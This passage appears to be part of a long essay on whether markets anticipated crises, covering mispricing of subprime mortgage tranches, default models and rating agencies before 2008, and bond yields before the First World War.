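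Status and large bonuses may explain some of the purchases. The managers might also have hedged in ways that property records don't show, for instance by betting against homebuilder shares. Cheng and colleagues warn that expensive houses in good suburbs are weak evidence of what their owners thought of subprime borrowers. But it is hard to see why these managers would have bought second homes if they had expected a national crash.

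The losses of mortgage companies and banks are consistent with this. Foote and colleagues stress that the intermediaries' own losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008, not the losses of the outsiders they had supposedly fooled. The insurer AIG had sold insurance on mortgage-backed CDOs, and as late as August 2007 AIG's Joseph Cassano told investors he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which the company would lose a single dollar on them.

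In the other cases, earlier moves by better-informed traders counted against a slow market. Here the professionals with the most information were among the last to move, so they were slow because of their beliefs about house prices rather than a lack of information. *Making sense of the subprime crisis* (Willen, 2008) showed that analysts had estimated fairly well how many borrowers would default if prices fell, but thought such a fall very unlikely.

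### Were AAA tranches too expensive before the crisis?

Pricing BBB- tranches near 100 was clearly a mistake. It is harder to tell whether AAA tranches were mispriced, because securities that fail only in a catastrophe look safe before one happens.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, argued that investors had relied too narrowly on ratings, which measure how likely a bond is to default, or how much it should lose on average, but not the economic conditions in which it would default. Suppose two bonds have the same rating and each has a 5 percent chance of paying nothing instead of $100, but one defaults at random and the other defaults only in a depression. If investors value a dollar in a depression twice as much as in normal times, and interest is ignored, the first bond is worth $95 and the second about $90.50. Pooling debt and slicing it into tranches produces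 bonds like the second, because unrelated defaults average out in a large pool and only a general slump can cause losses in the top tranche.

To measure the mispricing, they used the CDX, an index of default insurance on large and financially sound American companies, which also traded in tranches. The calculation had three steps:

- From five-year options on the S&P 500, they worked out what investors would pay today for a dollar payable at each future level of the index. Jackwerth's odds for 2020 come from the same kind of calculation.
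- A model of company values gave the share of companies that would default at each index level. They set the model so that it reproduced the actual cost of insuring the whole pool.
- They then calculated each tranche's payments at every index level and priced them with the values from the first step.

By this measure, someone who bought an AAA tranche of the CDX could have earned four to five times as much extra yield by taking comparable risks in the options market. The gap remained even when the calculation excluded falls of more than 60 percent in share prices over five years, so it didn't depend on investors fearing a larger crash. Between 2004 and 2007, senior tranches paid about the same as ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating, as one would expect if investors relied on the rating alone.

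Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, found this odd because hedge funds and large banks traded heavily in both markets and should have noticed a fivefold difference. The result also implied that the riskiest tranches, which hedge funds typically bought, were much too cheap.

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues object to the second step. Coval and colleagues had matched only the cost of five-year insurance and had assumed that companies default only at the end of the five years. Insurance for shorter periods cost more than such a model can explain. Sound companies rarely drift into default within a year, so the price of short-term insurance must reflect sudden collapses, such as those caused by a fraud or a lost lawsuit. These mostly strike one company at a time and hurt the junior tranche. Once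 the model includes enough of them to match short-term prices, a smaller part of the total risk comes from general slumps, so the senior tranche should carry a lower premium. With this change, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues could explain the prices of all tranches before the crisis and found little sign of mispricing relative to options.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question, since a model that fits the prices of insurance contracts of every length is more credible than one that fits a single length. But it shows only that tranche and option prices were consistent with each other, which they could also have been if investors in both markets underestimated the chance of a catastrophe. Option prices could not settle this, because no traded option paid off only in a crash deep enough to reach the safest tranche, which was untouched until losses exceeded 30 percent of the pool. Seo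 and Wachter, in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, report that the cost of insuring senior tranches was close to zero through most of 2006 and 2007 and rose sharply in 2008. A model in which the probability of disaster changes over time can explain both these prices and those of options. In that model, insurance was cheap in 2006 because investors thought a disaster unlikely, but the model does not show whether they had good reason to think so.

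All three papers deal with corporate debt, which has decades of default records. Subprime loans had a short history, nearly all of it from years of rising house prices, so AAA mortgage tranches could have been badly mispriced even if corporate ones were not. The ABX premiums suggest that the mortgage tranches were indeed badly mispriced. At the January 2007 premium of 0.09 percent, a seller of insurance collected about 45 cents over five years for each $100 insured, enough to cover a 1.8 percent chance of losing a quarter of the $100. July's premium of 0.76 percent would cover about a 15 percent chance of the same loss. The July contract covered somewhat worse loans, but house prices had already begun to fall by January. The eightfold rise in six months suggests that investors were beginning to consider a risk they had left out.

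### Did AAA prices then fall too far?

By December 2007 the AAA index had fallen far enough to imply losses of about 49 percent on subprime loans made in 2006, according to two Wachovia analysts. Losses would reach about that level if every borrower defaulted and lenders recovered half of each loan, or if half the borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered nothing from them. Most Wall Street analysts expected losses of 10 to 15 percent. Salmon (2007), in *How to Test the Accuracy of the ABX*, took the gap as proof that the index was a bad guide to the mortgage market.

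The Morgan Stanley deal offers a rough check on both figures. Losses wiped out all the tranches below AAA, which made up 18.7 percent of the pool, so the analysts' 15 percent was too low. By 2020 the AAA tranches still outstanding came to about 11 percent of the original pool. Even if they pay nothing more, total losses can't exceed 30 percent, so 49 percent was much too high, at least for this deal.

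Prices kept falling until early 2009. *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) concluded that no reasonable default rate could explain the prices. Collin-Dufresne (2009), discussing the paper, summarized its calculation that even default rates above 50 percent, with lenders recovering less than a tenth of each loan, didn't match the prices. Stanton and Wallace also found that the index moved only weakly with the loans' actual performance.

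The usual explanation is forced selling. Funds and banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage securities, and in 2007 and 2008 their lenders withdrew funding. Investors who might have bought at low prices could not borrow either. Accounting rules made this worse by requiring most holders to value their securities at market prices, often taken from the ABX. When the index fell, a bank's reported capital fell too, which pushed it to sell more. Saleuddin and Jansson mention one large holder that was accused of not marking down its positions and that avoided having to raise new capital at the worst moment.

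Saleuddin and Jansson dispute that prices had stopped reflecting the condition of the loans. Stanton and Wallace's simple model assumes that every borrower who doesn't default repays in full after one year. But with houses worth less than the debt, hardly anyone could refinance, so the loans stayed exposed to default for years. Saleuddin and Jansson compared AAA prices from July 2007 to December 2013 with two things investors could observe each month: the share of borrowers more than 60 days behind, and how much protection the lower tranches still gave. Together these explained a substantial part of the price changes, even after adjusting for employment, bank shares and the VIX. This is good evidence that traders were paying attention to the loans, but weaker evidence that the level of prices was right, because a price can respond to every monthly report and still be 20 points too low.

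Others also doubted that prices reflected a fire sale. Imerman, Mason and colleagues (2018), in *Market Dynamics among the ABX Index, Credit Default Swaps, and Mortgage-Backed Bonds*, attribute the gaps between the index and the bonds it covered to differences in what traders in each market knew. In spring 2009, as the US government planned to help private investors buy such assets, economists at Harvard and Princeton concluded that credit prices were not at fire-sale levels, according to Naked Capitalism's *Harvard, Princeton Economists Say No Fire Sale Prices* (2009).

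The eventual losses seem to support the view that prices were too low. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed privately issued American mortgage securities to the end of 2013. Those with an original AAA rating had lost 2.3 percent on average, and AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well. On these figures, an investor who bought at the low and waited made a large profit, and even one who paid full price in 2006 lost little.

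Their average doesn't show whether the ABX was wrong, for two reasons. First, the index covered the AAA tranches that were last in line for repayment. In the Morgan Stanley deal, one AAA tranche had been repaid in full by February 2009, while the one in the ABX still had 36 percent outstanding in 2020 and a rating close to default. The deal's AAA tranches as a group can lose at most 14 percent of their original value. Second, senior tranches rarely record a loss before their final maturity, 2036 in this deal, even when too few good loans remain to repay them, so a count that stops in 2013 is bound to miss some losses.

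As in 2020, the outcome depended partly on a rescue. The government and the Federal Reserve supported banks, homeowners and mortgage investors on a scale that nobody could count on in early 2009, and many more borrowers would have defaulted without that support. Prices at the low were probably lower than a fair estimate of the losses justified, because few investors had cash to buy. That would not make the prices of 2006 more reasonable. A bank that had borrowed to buy AAA tranches could fail in 2008 even if those securities later repaid nearly everything, and the 9 cents a year per $100 that insurers charged in January 2007 left almost nothing to cover that risk.

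## Risk models and the nationwide fall in house prices

The investors who insured $100 of AAA mortgage securities for 9 cents a year in January 2007 had detailed records of the loans and statistical models for forecasting defaults. Willen and three other economists, Kristopher Gerardi, Andreas Lehnert and Shane Sherlund, asked which part of such forecasts had gone wrong. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, they wrote

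df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in those prices. If each 1 percent fall in prices pushes another 0.5 percent of borrowers into foreclosure, a 20 percent fall adds 10 percent. An analyst who forecast that only 2 percent of borrowers would be added might have known the sensitivity but expected prices to fall by just 4 percent, or might have expected the full 20 percent fall but thought borrowers were one-fifth as sensitive as they were. The first mistake is easier to excuse, because analysts can estimate the sensitivity from old loans, but nobody can reliably forecast house prices.

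### Fitting a model to years of rising prices

In any month, a borrower can default, pay the mortgage off early (usually by selling the house or refinancing), or keep paying. Analysts build a default model by using the records of many past loans to estimate how the monthly chance of each outcome depends on factors such as the loan's age, the borrower's credit score, interest rates and unemployment. To forecast losses on a new pool, they enter the new loans' characteristics and an assumed future for the economy, then add up the monthly chances of default.

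Risk models account for house prices mainly through the size of the loan relative to the current value of the house. Suppose a borrower owes $90,000 on a house that cost $100,000 and then loses their job. If the house is now worth $110,000, they can sell it, repay the loan and keep most of the difference. If it is worth $80,000, a sale leaves them $10,000 short, and they may well stop paying. Even people in serious financial trouble therefore rarely default while prices are rising. Prices strongly affect defaults only once owners owe about as much as their houses are worth, or more.

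Almost all the available data came from good years for housing. The industry's standard database held few loans from before 2000, and its data through the end of 2004 covered no national housing bust. Analysts knew this was a problem. In June 2005, those at one large bank declined to project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5 percent because their data "contained no meaningful home price declines".

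Refinancing also hid some of the failures. When someone refinanced twice and then lost the house, loan records contain two repaid loans and one default, while records that follow the owner contain one purchase and one foreclosure.

### What the data through 2004 could predict

To find out what an analyst could have known, Willen and colleagues fitted a model to subprime loans from 2000 to 2004, then gave it the actual paths of house prices, unemployment, oil prices and interest rates through 2007. The model predicted that 9.3 percent of loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9 percent of those made in 2004. It also predicted that early repayments would fall from 68 to 57 percent. The model got the direction right, but defaults rose far more than it predicted.

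They did better with public property records from Massachusetts, which follow each owner through every refinancing and include a local bust, when house prices fell by more than 20 percent between 1988 and 1992. The table shows the share of actual foreclosures among people who had bought homes with subprime loans that each version of the model predicted by the end of 2007.

| Data behind the model | Homes bought in 2004 | Homes bought in 2005 |
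|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, including the bust | Just over half | About a third |
| 2000–2004, rising prices only | Almost 85% | 63% |

The longer record gave worse forecasts than the shorter one, even though it included a bust. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, so such buyers appeared only 3.4 times as likely as others to face foreclosure in the longer record, compared with 5.5 times in the shorter one. The shorter record also gave roughly the right foreclosure rates for owners who owed more than their houses were worth, although it contained almost no such owners. This was partly luck, because the model's equation curved in the right way beyond the range of the data.

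The four economists conclude that models fitted to data through 2004 would have predicted large losses for anyone who knew how house prices would move. That is a fair conclusion for Massachusetts, but it overstates the performance of the national model, whose forecast rose by less than a fifth from one year's loans to the next. They also concede that an analyst could have chosen the version with the lowest default rates and seen little cause for alarm.

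Comparing cities where prices had risen a little with cities where they had risen a lot would have given a better warning, because analysts could use the difference to estimate the effect of a national fall without having seen one. In April 2006, analysts at JPMorgan pointed out that 20 percent of recent subprime borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent since the loans began, compared with 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 percent. Extending the bank's estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent and losses of 4 percent after two years. The actual figures for loans made in 2005 were 39 percent and 4.3 percent.

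### A 5 percent chance of a "meltdown"

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published forecasts for a typical pool of subprime loans under five paths for house prices. The first four columns below come from the version in Foote and colleagues. The last column raises the probability of a meltdown to 30 percent and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

| Scenario | House prices, per year | Lehman's odds | Loss on the pool | Odds with meltdown at 30% |
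|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1.4% | 11% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 3.2% | 11% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 37% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% | 11% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% | 30% |

Accounts differ on how far house prices fall in the meltdown scenario. The introduction to the study by Willen and colleagues describes a fall of 5 percent over the life of the deal, but the study later gives minus 5 percent "for the next three years", and Foote and colleagues state that the rate is annualized. The annual reading must be right, because if these were total changes, prices would rise less in the "aggressive" scenario than in the base case. At minus 5 percent a year, prices fall by about 14 percent over three years.

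House prices did slightly worse than that over the next three years. In late 2008 the ABX index implied that such a pool would lose 18.3 percent, close to Lehman's 17.1 percent, and by 2012 analysts expected about 22 percent. Lehman's analysts had therefore judged well how sensitive losses were to house prices, and their mistake, if it was one, was in the probability they gave to such a fall in prices.

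On those odds, the expected loss was

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0 percent.

Raising the probability of a meltdown sixfold, to 30 percent, increases the expected loss by only about half, to 8.9 percent. An owner of the whole pool could have survived a loss of that size.

Owners of single tranches were much more exposed to an error in the odds. According to Foote and colleagues, the report warned of massive losses in the meltdown on all but the highest-rated tranches. Suppose a middle tranche repays in full in the four milder scenarios and loses everything in the meltdown. Its expected loss equals the odds of the meltdown, so it rises from 5 to 30 percent. The lowest-rated tranches would also fail in the pessimistic scenario, so their chance of failure rises from 20 to 41 percent. Ignoring interest, a fair price for them would then be about 59. BBB-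 tranches from a slightly later period traded at 62 in February 2007, so a change of this size in investors' odds could explain that first collapse in the ABX.

### Was 5 percent a reasonable guess?

Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. A standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to add one imaginary fall and one imaginary rise to the record. With 33 years and no falls, the chance of a fall in the next year is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. On that record alone, assigning a 5 percent chance to three bad years in a row was not careless.

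Analysts at a third bank objected that house prices had often fallen when adjusted for inflation. Counting past falls also ignores how high prices had climbed. Paolo Pellegrini, who worked for John Paulson, calculated that inflation-adjusted prices had risen 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 percent a year in the next five years. He concluded that they would have to drop almost 40 percent to return to trend. Those two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about a quarter, but even that is much more than the 14 percent in Lehman's worst scenario. The probabilities Lehman gave its scenarios implied that prices would grow by an average of about 5 percent a year for the next three years.

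Economists disagreed in 2005 about whether houses were overvalued. Willen and colleagues don't try to settle whether the fall was predictable, but they conclude that an investor could honestly have believed prices would not fall much. That belief became harder to excuse over time. In its regular updates on house prices, JPMorgan reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and still said the bottom was near in September 2007, but the title of its November update began with "UGLY!"

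### Rating agencies and defaults that come together

Standard & Poor's, one of the main rating agencies, made the opposite mistake from Lehman's. In September 2005 it tested mortgage securities against a two-year fall in house prices of 30 percent for the half of the pool near the coasts and 10 percent for the other half. The average fall of 20 percent was roughly what happened by the spring of 2008. Yet the agency forecast losses of only 5.8 percent on the loans and predicted that no investment-grade tranche would default or be downgraded.

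Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario, got more than twice the loss, and wrote that the agency's numbers "greatly understate the risk". Standard & Poor's repeated the test in May 2006 with a mild recession added, and still predicted no downgrades for A-rated tranches and few for BBB ones. Its forecast for the first three years was about right, but it badly underestimated later losses.

The agency's past success may explain why investors trusted it. Only 1.2 percent of the 4,826 mortgage securities it rated BBB between 1978 and 2004 had defaulted, and it had upgraded over five times as many as it had downgraded. But the loan database behind its models began in 1998. Löffler (2008) reports in *Caught in the Housing Crash* that analysts at Fitch, another agency, admitted their models "would break down completely" if house prices fell for a long time.

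Underestimating how sensitive defaults are to house prices also makes defaults look less connected than they are. Many analysts thought subprime borrowers' troubles were personal, such as illness or divorce, and so unlikely to affect many borrowers at once.

The damage was greatest in CDOs, which held perhaps 100 low-rated tranches each. Suppose each tranche has a 5 percent chance of losing everything, and the CDO's senior tranche is safe unless more than 20 of the 100 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 20 fail is about one in 50 million. If all 100 fail in a national housing crash and none fails otherwise, the chance is 5 percent. Standard & Poor's believed that BBB tranches would survive a national crash, and anyone who agreed had reason to think the true chance was closer to one in 50 million than to 5 percent.

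Foote and colleagues report that, among securities issued in 2006, investors suffered losses on fewer than 10 percent of AAA mortgage securities but on about 90 percent of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs.

In October 2005 one bank's analysts noted that a downgrade alone could be "disastrous" for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices. This was much of what went wrong in the summer of 2007, but the analysts mentioned it only in passing in a report that was otherwise optimistic about subprime loans.

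### Lenders who changed their behaviour

A model fitted to old loans can also fail because lenders have started to choose their customers differently, so new borrowers are no longer much like earlier ones.

Two applicants can have the same credit score even though one is about to lose their job. A lender who will hold the loan for 30 years has good reason to find this out and refuse, while one who plans to sell the loan next month has less reason to ask. When lenders keep their loans, the records show few defaults at that score, partly because the lenders refused some risky applicants, and the data don't include those refusals.

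Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that default models miss changes in lenders' incentives, and demonstrate this with securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported information suggested a weaker borrower. A model fitted to earlier loans would then predict too few defaults, even if its user knew future house prices.

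In the data that Willen and colleagues used, borrowers with reported debts of exactly 80 percent of the house's value defaulted substantially more often than those with slightly larger or smaller debts. Many had apparently taken out a second loan that the records missed. The interest rate on these mortgages was no higher, so investors were not paid for the extra risk.

It is hard to know how much of the crisis such changes explain. A model based on earlier loans used the reported characteristics of loans made in 2005 and 2006 to predict that 4.55 percent would default within a year, but 9.28 percent did. Either falling house prices or worse borrowers could have produced the gap. The better Massachusetts model took actual house prices into account and still missed more than a third of the foreclosures on homes bought in 2005. Willen and colleagues acknowledge that either hidden deterioration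 or a poor estimate of the effect of prices could be the reason, and that no research had separated the two.

Lehman's forecast suggests that lenders' behaviour mattered less than house prices. Its analysts had data only on older loans, so if new borrowers had been much riskier in unreported ways, losses should have far exceeded the 17 percent forecast for a meltdown. Later estimates of 18 to 22 percent are consistent with some deterioration in borrowers, but house prices also fell further than in Lehman's scenario.

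### The official stress test

The US government relied on a default model too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, had to hold enough capital to survive a simulated slump. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), designed the test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) calls it a "spectacular failure" and notes that it was the only earlier American attempt to tie capital requirements to stress tests.

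Frame and colleagues examined the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO never changed the model or re-estimated its parameters while the rule was in force, so the test could not reflect any change in how borrowers or lenders behaved. They also found the assumed path of house prices "insufficiently dire".

Fannie Mae ran a stress scenario in which house prices dropped 5 percent at once and then returned to normal growth. This looks severe for the first few months, but three years of normal growth undo most of the damage. Subprime borrowers needed to refinance within two or three years, so a long slump was much more dangerous to them than a sudden dip.

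### Did ordinary forecasting tools give a warning?

Löffler blames the people who used the models rather than the models themselves. To show this, he tried one of the simplest forecasting equations there is:

yₜ = a + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Here yₜ is the percentage change in house prices this quarter, yₜ₋₁ is last quarter's change, a is a constant and εₜ is a random shock. The coefficient ρ measures how long a boom or slump persists. If ρ is 0.9, nine-tenths of an unusual change carries over into the next quarter. Löffler estimated the equation with data up to June 2005 and simulated 100,000 possible paths for prices up to the third quarter of 2008.

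The answer depended on the price index. With the Case-Shiller national index, which began in 1987, ρ was 0.92, and even on a path in the worst 0.1 percent, prices did little more than level off. OFHEO's index went back to 1975, and after adjusting it for inflation, Löffler got a ρ of 0.53. The worst 1 percent of paths then ended at least 2 percent below the actual level of late 2008. He also tried more elaborate models, and the one that best fitted the data by a common measure gave a much deeper slump. Without the inflation adjustment, the 1-in-100 case almost exactly matched the actual level.

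Banks usually aim to survive any event with a yearly probability above about 0.1 percent. Löffler argues that by that standard they should have held enough capital to survive the crash. Fannie Mae aimed to be as safe as an AA-rated company, which historically had less than a 0.1 percent chance of defaulting over three years. In Löffler's simulations, more than 3 percent of house-price paths ended below Fannie Mae's own stress scenario.

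There were precedents abroad as well. Löffler cites research by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who found that the American housing boom was larger than those before the banking crises in Spain, Norway, Finland, Sweden and Japan.

His choice of index is open to question. He says that a careful analyst would have distrusted the Case-Shiller result, because a standard statistical test could not rule out that price growth would accelerate forever. This is good practice, but it was easier to insist on in 2008 than in 2005, and a bank that checked only Case-Shiller would have seen no cause for concern. The OFHEO index also recorded a milder slump. Its largest quarterly fall up to late 2008 was 3.3 percent after inflation, compared with 6.9 percent for Case-Shiller, and house prices fell further after that.

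Still, Löffler is persuasive about capital. Analysts at Lehman, which went bankrupt in September 2008, had given a meltdown a 5 percent chance, far more than a bank is supposed to ignore when deciding how much capital to hold.

Löffler is less persuasive on whether investors mispriced mortgage securities. A bank should prepare for a 1 percent chance of ruin, but the same chance lowers the fair price of a $100 tranche by only about $1, or perhaps $2 if investors especially dislike losing money in a slump. Lehman had already put the odds of a crash higher than that. To justify a much lower price in 2005 or 2006, an investor needed a reason to think a crash was far more likely than past price changes suggested. The high level of house prices was such a reason, but Löffler's equation includes only changes in prices. It would have given the same forecast after any boom that ended with the same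 quarterly growth, however expensive houses had become.

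## Bond and stock markets before the two world wars

The mortgage analysts of 2005 had no nationwide fall in house prices in their data. Investors in July 1914 had a similar gap in their experience, because no war had involved all of Europe's great powers since Napoleon's defeat 99 years earlier. By the late 1930s, many people in finance remembered what a world war had done to their savings. Comparing the two wars suggests how much a precedent helps investors, though governments also gave them far more warning the second time.

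### How bond yields reflect the threat of war

A government bond pays fixed sums, so when its price falls, its yield (the annual return to someone who buys at that price) rises. This is simplest to see with British consols, which paid interest forever:

yield = annual interest ÷ price.

A consol paying £2.50 a year yields about 3.3 percent at a price of £76 and 3.6 percent at £70.

War lowers the value of bond payments in several ways. Governments borrow heavily, which pushes up interest rates. They also let prices rise. According to Columbia Business School, prices rise by about 20 percent over the first four years of a typical war, so £100 then buys what £83 bought before. A government that loses may default or disappear. Shares are a less direct gauge, because a war that ruins a shipping line can enrich an arms manufacturer.

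Investors knew long before 1914 that a European war would damage financial markets. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes an 1885 article in The Economist predicting that such a war would bring heavy borrowing, a drain of gold from London and bankruptcy for Russia, "possibly accompanied by revolution". In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately lower the prices of securities by 25 to 50 percent.

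If losses are that large, even a modest change in the odds of war should be visible in bond prices. Suppose a perpetual bond yields 4 percent and would lose 40 percent of its value in a war. If the probability of war rises by 10 percentage points, the bond's price falls by 4 percent and its yield rises by about 17 basis points.

### From the assassination to the closing of the exchanges

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, collected the yields and interest rates, in percent, that The Economist published weekly for the great powers' bonds and for commercial bills, which were short-term loans to businesses.

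| 1914 | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany | Commercial bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 | 2.38 |
| 3 July | 3.31 | 3.58 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.90 | 1.88 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 | 2.00 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 | 2.13 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 | 2.56 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 | 5.00 |

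In the week after the assassination, none of these yields rose. British consols kept gaining until 17 July. French yields drifted upward, but they had started in mid-June, before the assassination, so the crisis can't be the main reason.

Austrian bonds are the exception. Between 10 and 17 July, a week before Austria's ultimatum to Serbia became public, their yield rose by 29 basis points, equivalent to a fall of about 6 percent in price. Ferguson mentions this only in passing, but it is the best sign that some investors expected trouble. British, Russian and German bonds hardly moved that week, as one would expect if those investors foresaw a war limited to Austria and Serbia. Copper traders in January 2020 similarly priced in a problem confined to China.

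The earliest English-language suggestion Ferguson could find that the crisis might have financial consequences appeared on page 19 of The Times of London on 22 July. The newspaper reported that worsening relations between Austria and Serbia had depressed opening prices and distracted members of the stock exchange from the Home Rule crisis in Ireland, which until then had worried them more.

Heavy selling began across Europe once the ultimatum became known on 24 July. NatWest Group's *August 1914* describes how investors moved their selling from one exchange to the next as each closed. They could do this because the same bonds traded in many cities. Global Financial Data gives the example of a Russian bond listed in London, New York, Paris, Berlin, Amsterdam and St Petersburg.

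Vienna's exchange closed on 27 July, the day before Austria declared war on Serbia. London's markets for foreign exchange and short-term loans broke down that week, according to Oxford University Press. *A Popular History of The Great War* recounts that seven London brokerage firms failed on 29 July. According to Ferguson, every exchange on the continent had shut by 30 July. Century Ireland's *Current crisis grinds stock exchange to a standstill* reports that the Bank of France raised its lending rate from 3.5 to 4.5 percent that day, and the Bank of England also raised its rate. London and New York closed on 31 July, as Russia began general mobilization. By then, forward exchange rates on St Petersburg, Vienna and Berlin were no longer available.

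Much of the selling in that last week came from people who needed cash. London's stock dealers had bought shares with borrowed money, and as prices dropped, their shares became worth less than their debts. Foreign clients could not send London firms the money they owed, so banks called in their loans, which forced more sales. Europeans also sold American securities and brought the money home. The pound rose from $4.88 on 23 July to $6.25 on 4 August, the day Britain entered the war.

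The London exchange stayed closed until 4 January 1915, its first such closure since its founding in 1773. New York allowed limited bond trading from 28 November 1914 and lifted its last restrictions in April 1915.

### Why earlier crises had moved bonds so little

Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events affected London bond prices far less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. The confrontations over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before the First World War caused "scarcely a tremor". By 1913, every foreign government or colony with bonds in London except Greece and Nicaragua paid less than 2 percentage points more than Britain did.

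Ferguson thinks the calm is better explained by national bond markets becoming more separate than by the spread of the gold standard, closer financial ties between countries or changes in government budgets. Presumably, if a country's bonds belonged mostly to its own citizens, bad news about it had less effect on prices in London. But this is hard to reconcile with how quickly selling spread from exchange to exchange in July 1914. Ferguson concludes that this separation can't explain why London investors were so slow to see the danger that summer.

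Yields could have fallen without investors growing careless. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that improved finances explain part of the fall in poorer countries' borrowing costs, and examines whether better protection for lenders explains some of the rest. Such improvements would be a good reason to lend at lower rates to a country like Argentina, but they have little to do with the risk of war between Germany and Russia.

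The record of peaceful settlements probably matters more. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online stresses that the great powers repeatedly averted a general war in these years, usually through conferences and mediation. An investor who sold at each scare and bought back afterwards would have paid trading costs every time and gained nothing. But several peaceful outcomes in a row are weak evidence of safety. If each of five crises had carried a 10 percent chance of a general war, there would still have been a 59 percent chance that all five ended peacefully.

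Some commentators were much more confident that the great powers would stay at peace than the record justified. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that financial ties had made war between the great powers economically impossible. Henry Brailsford, who served on an international commission investigating the Balkan wars of 1912–13, believed there would be "no more wars among the six great powers".

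### What investors expected in July 1914

British consols lost 1.2 percent in the week to 24 July. If investors shared Bloch's view that a general war would cut prices by 25 to 50 percent, that fall corresponds to an increase of only 2 to 5 percentage points in the probability they assigned to war.

Ferguson takes the calm as evidence that the war wasn't very likely. He reasons that investors in London were well informed and close to people in power, so a likely war wouldn't have surprised them, and historians who trace a steady build-up to it from the 1870s or 1900s must be wrong. But elsewhere in the same paper he argues that easy money had given investors a false sense of security. This weakens his first argument, because if abundant credit had distorted prices, they are poor evidence of how likely war was.

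Investors may have worried about a war but expected it to be short and cheap. Prices after the outbreak support this explanation. While the London exchange was closed, people traded bonds in the street, and Ferguson used the few prices that The Times reported to estimate losses by the end of 1914:

- Russian bonds: 8.8 percent
- British consols: 9.3 percent
- French bonds: 13.2 percent
- Austrian bonds: 23 percent

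After five months of fighting, all of these were still smaller than the lower end of Bloch's range, and far too small given the losses that followed. Russia defaulted in February 1918, and by 1920 British government bonds had lost 46 percent after inflation, counting interest.

If investors in July had expected a war to lower consol prices by about 9 percent, the 1.2 percent fall by 24 July would imply a 13 percent chance of war instead of 2 to 5 percent. They would then have been more alert to the danger than they seem, but more mistaken about its effect on prices.

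Investors may also have reacted more strongly than the recorded prices show. The Russian yield stood at exactly 4.13 percent for eight weeks in a row, which suggests someone was copying an old quotation. In the final week, consols lost about 6 percent while Russian bonds lost less than 3, although Russia was in far greater danger. Consols were probably just easier to sell. Ferguson thinks prices might have collapsed as badly as in 1929 if the exchanges had stayed open.

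Bad data can't explain the calm of early July, however. The exchanges were open, and weekly changes in the prices of consols and commercial bills mostly suggested that investors were becoming less worried. In the published discussion of Ferguson's paper, the economist Edward Glaeser asked for detailed prices from 25 June to 1 August, which would show how quickly investors responded to each event.

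The most plausible account is that investors thought war was unlikely and expected limited damage if it came. Until the ultimatum, they had little public evidence that this crisis would end differently from earlier ones. They sold within days of it, so their reaction looks slow only when measured from the assassination almost four weeks earlier. Their estimate of the damage is harder to defend, since The Economist had described the likely consequences 29 years before.

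Adding more wars to a sample helps show whether investors misjudged the risk only if the sample also includes crises that did not lead to war. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to estimate how much risk investors saw before every war from 1816 to 2007, and found that they tended to underestimate it. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, question whether price swings after violence show that investors misjudged the risk. Bond prices fall when war breaks out even if investors had judged its odds correctly, so a study of wars alone makes investors look complacent. William Nordhaus made a similar objection to Ferguson's paper, which covers only major conflicts, and suggested also studying border incidents and rumours of war.

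### London in the 1930s

In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave "the prospect of a European war" as an example of something so uncertain that nobody could calculate its probability. He thought that in such cases people largely ignore possible changes and assume that the present will continue. To test this, Ferguson reasoned that an investor who remembered 1914 and feared another war should have sold British and continental bonds and bought gold, commodities and American shares. He then looked for such moves in prices before 1939.

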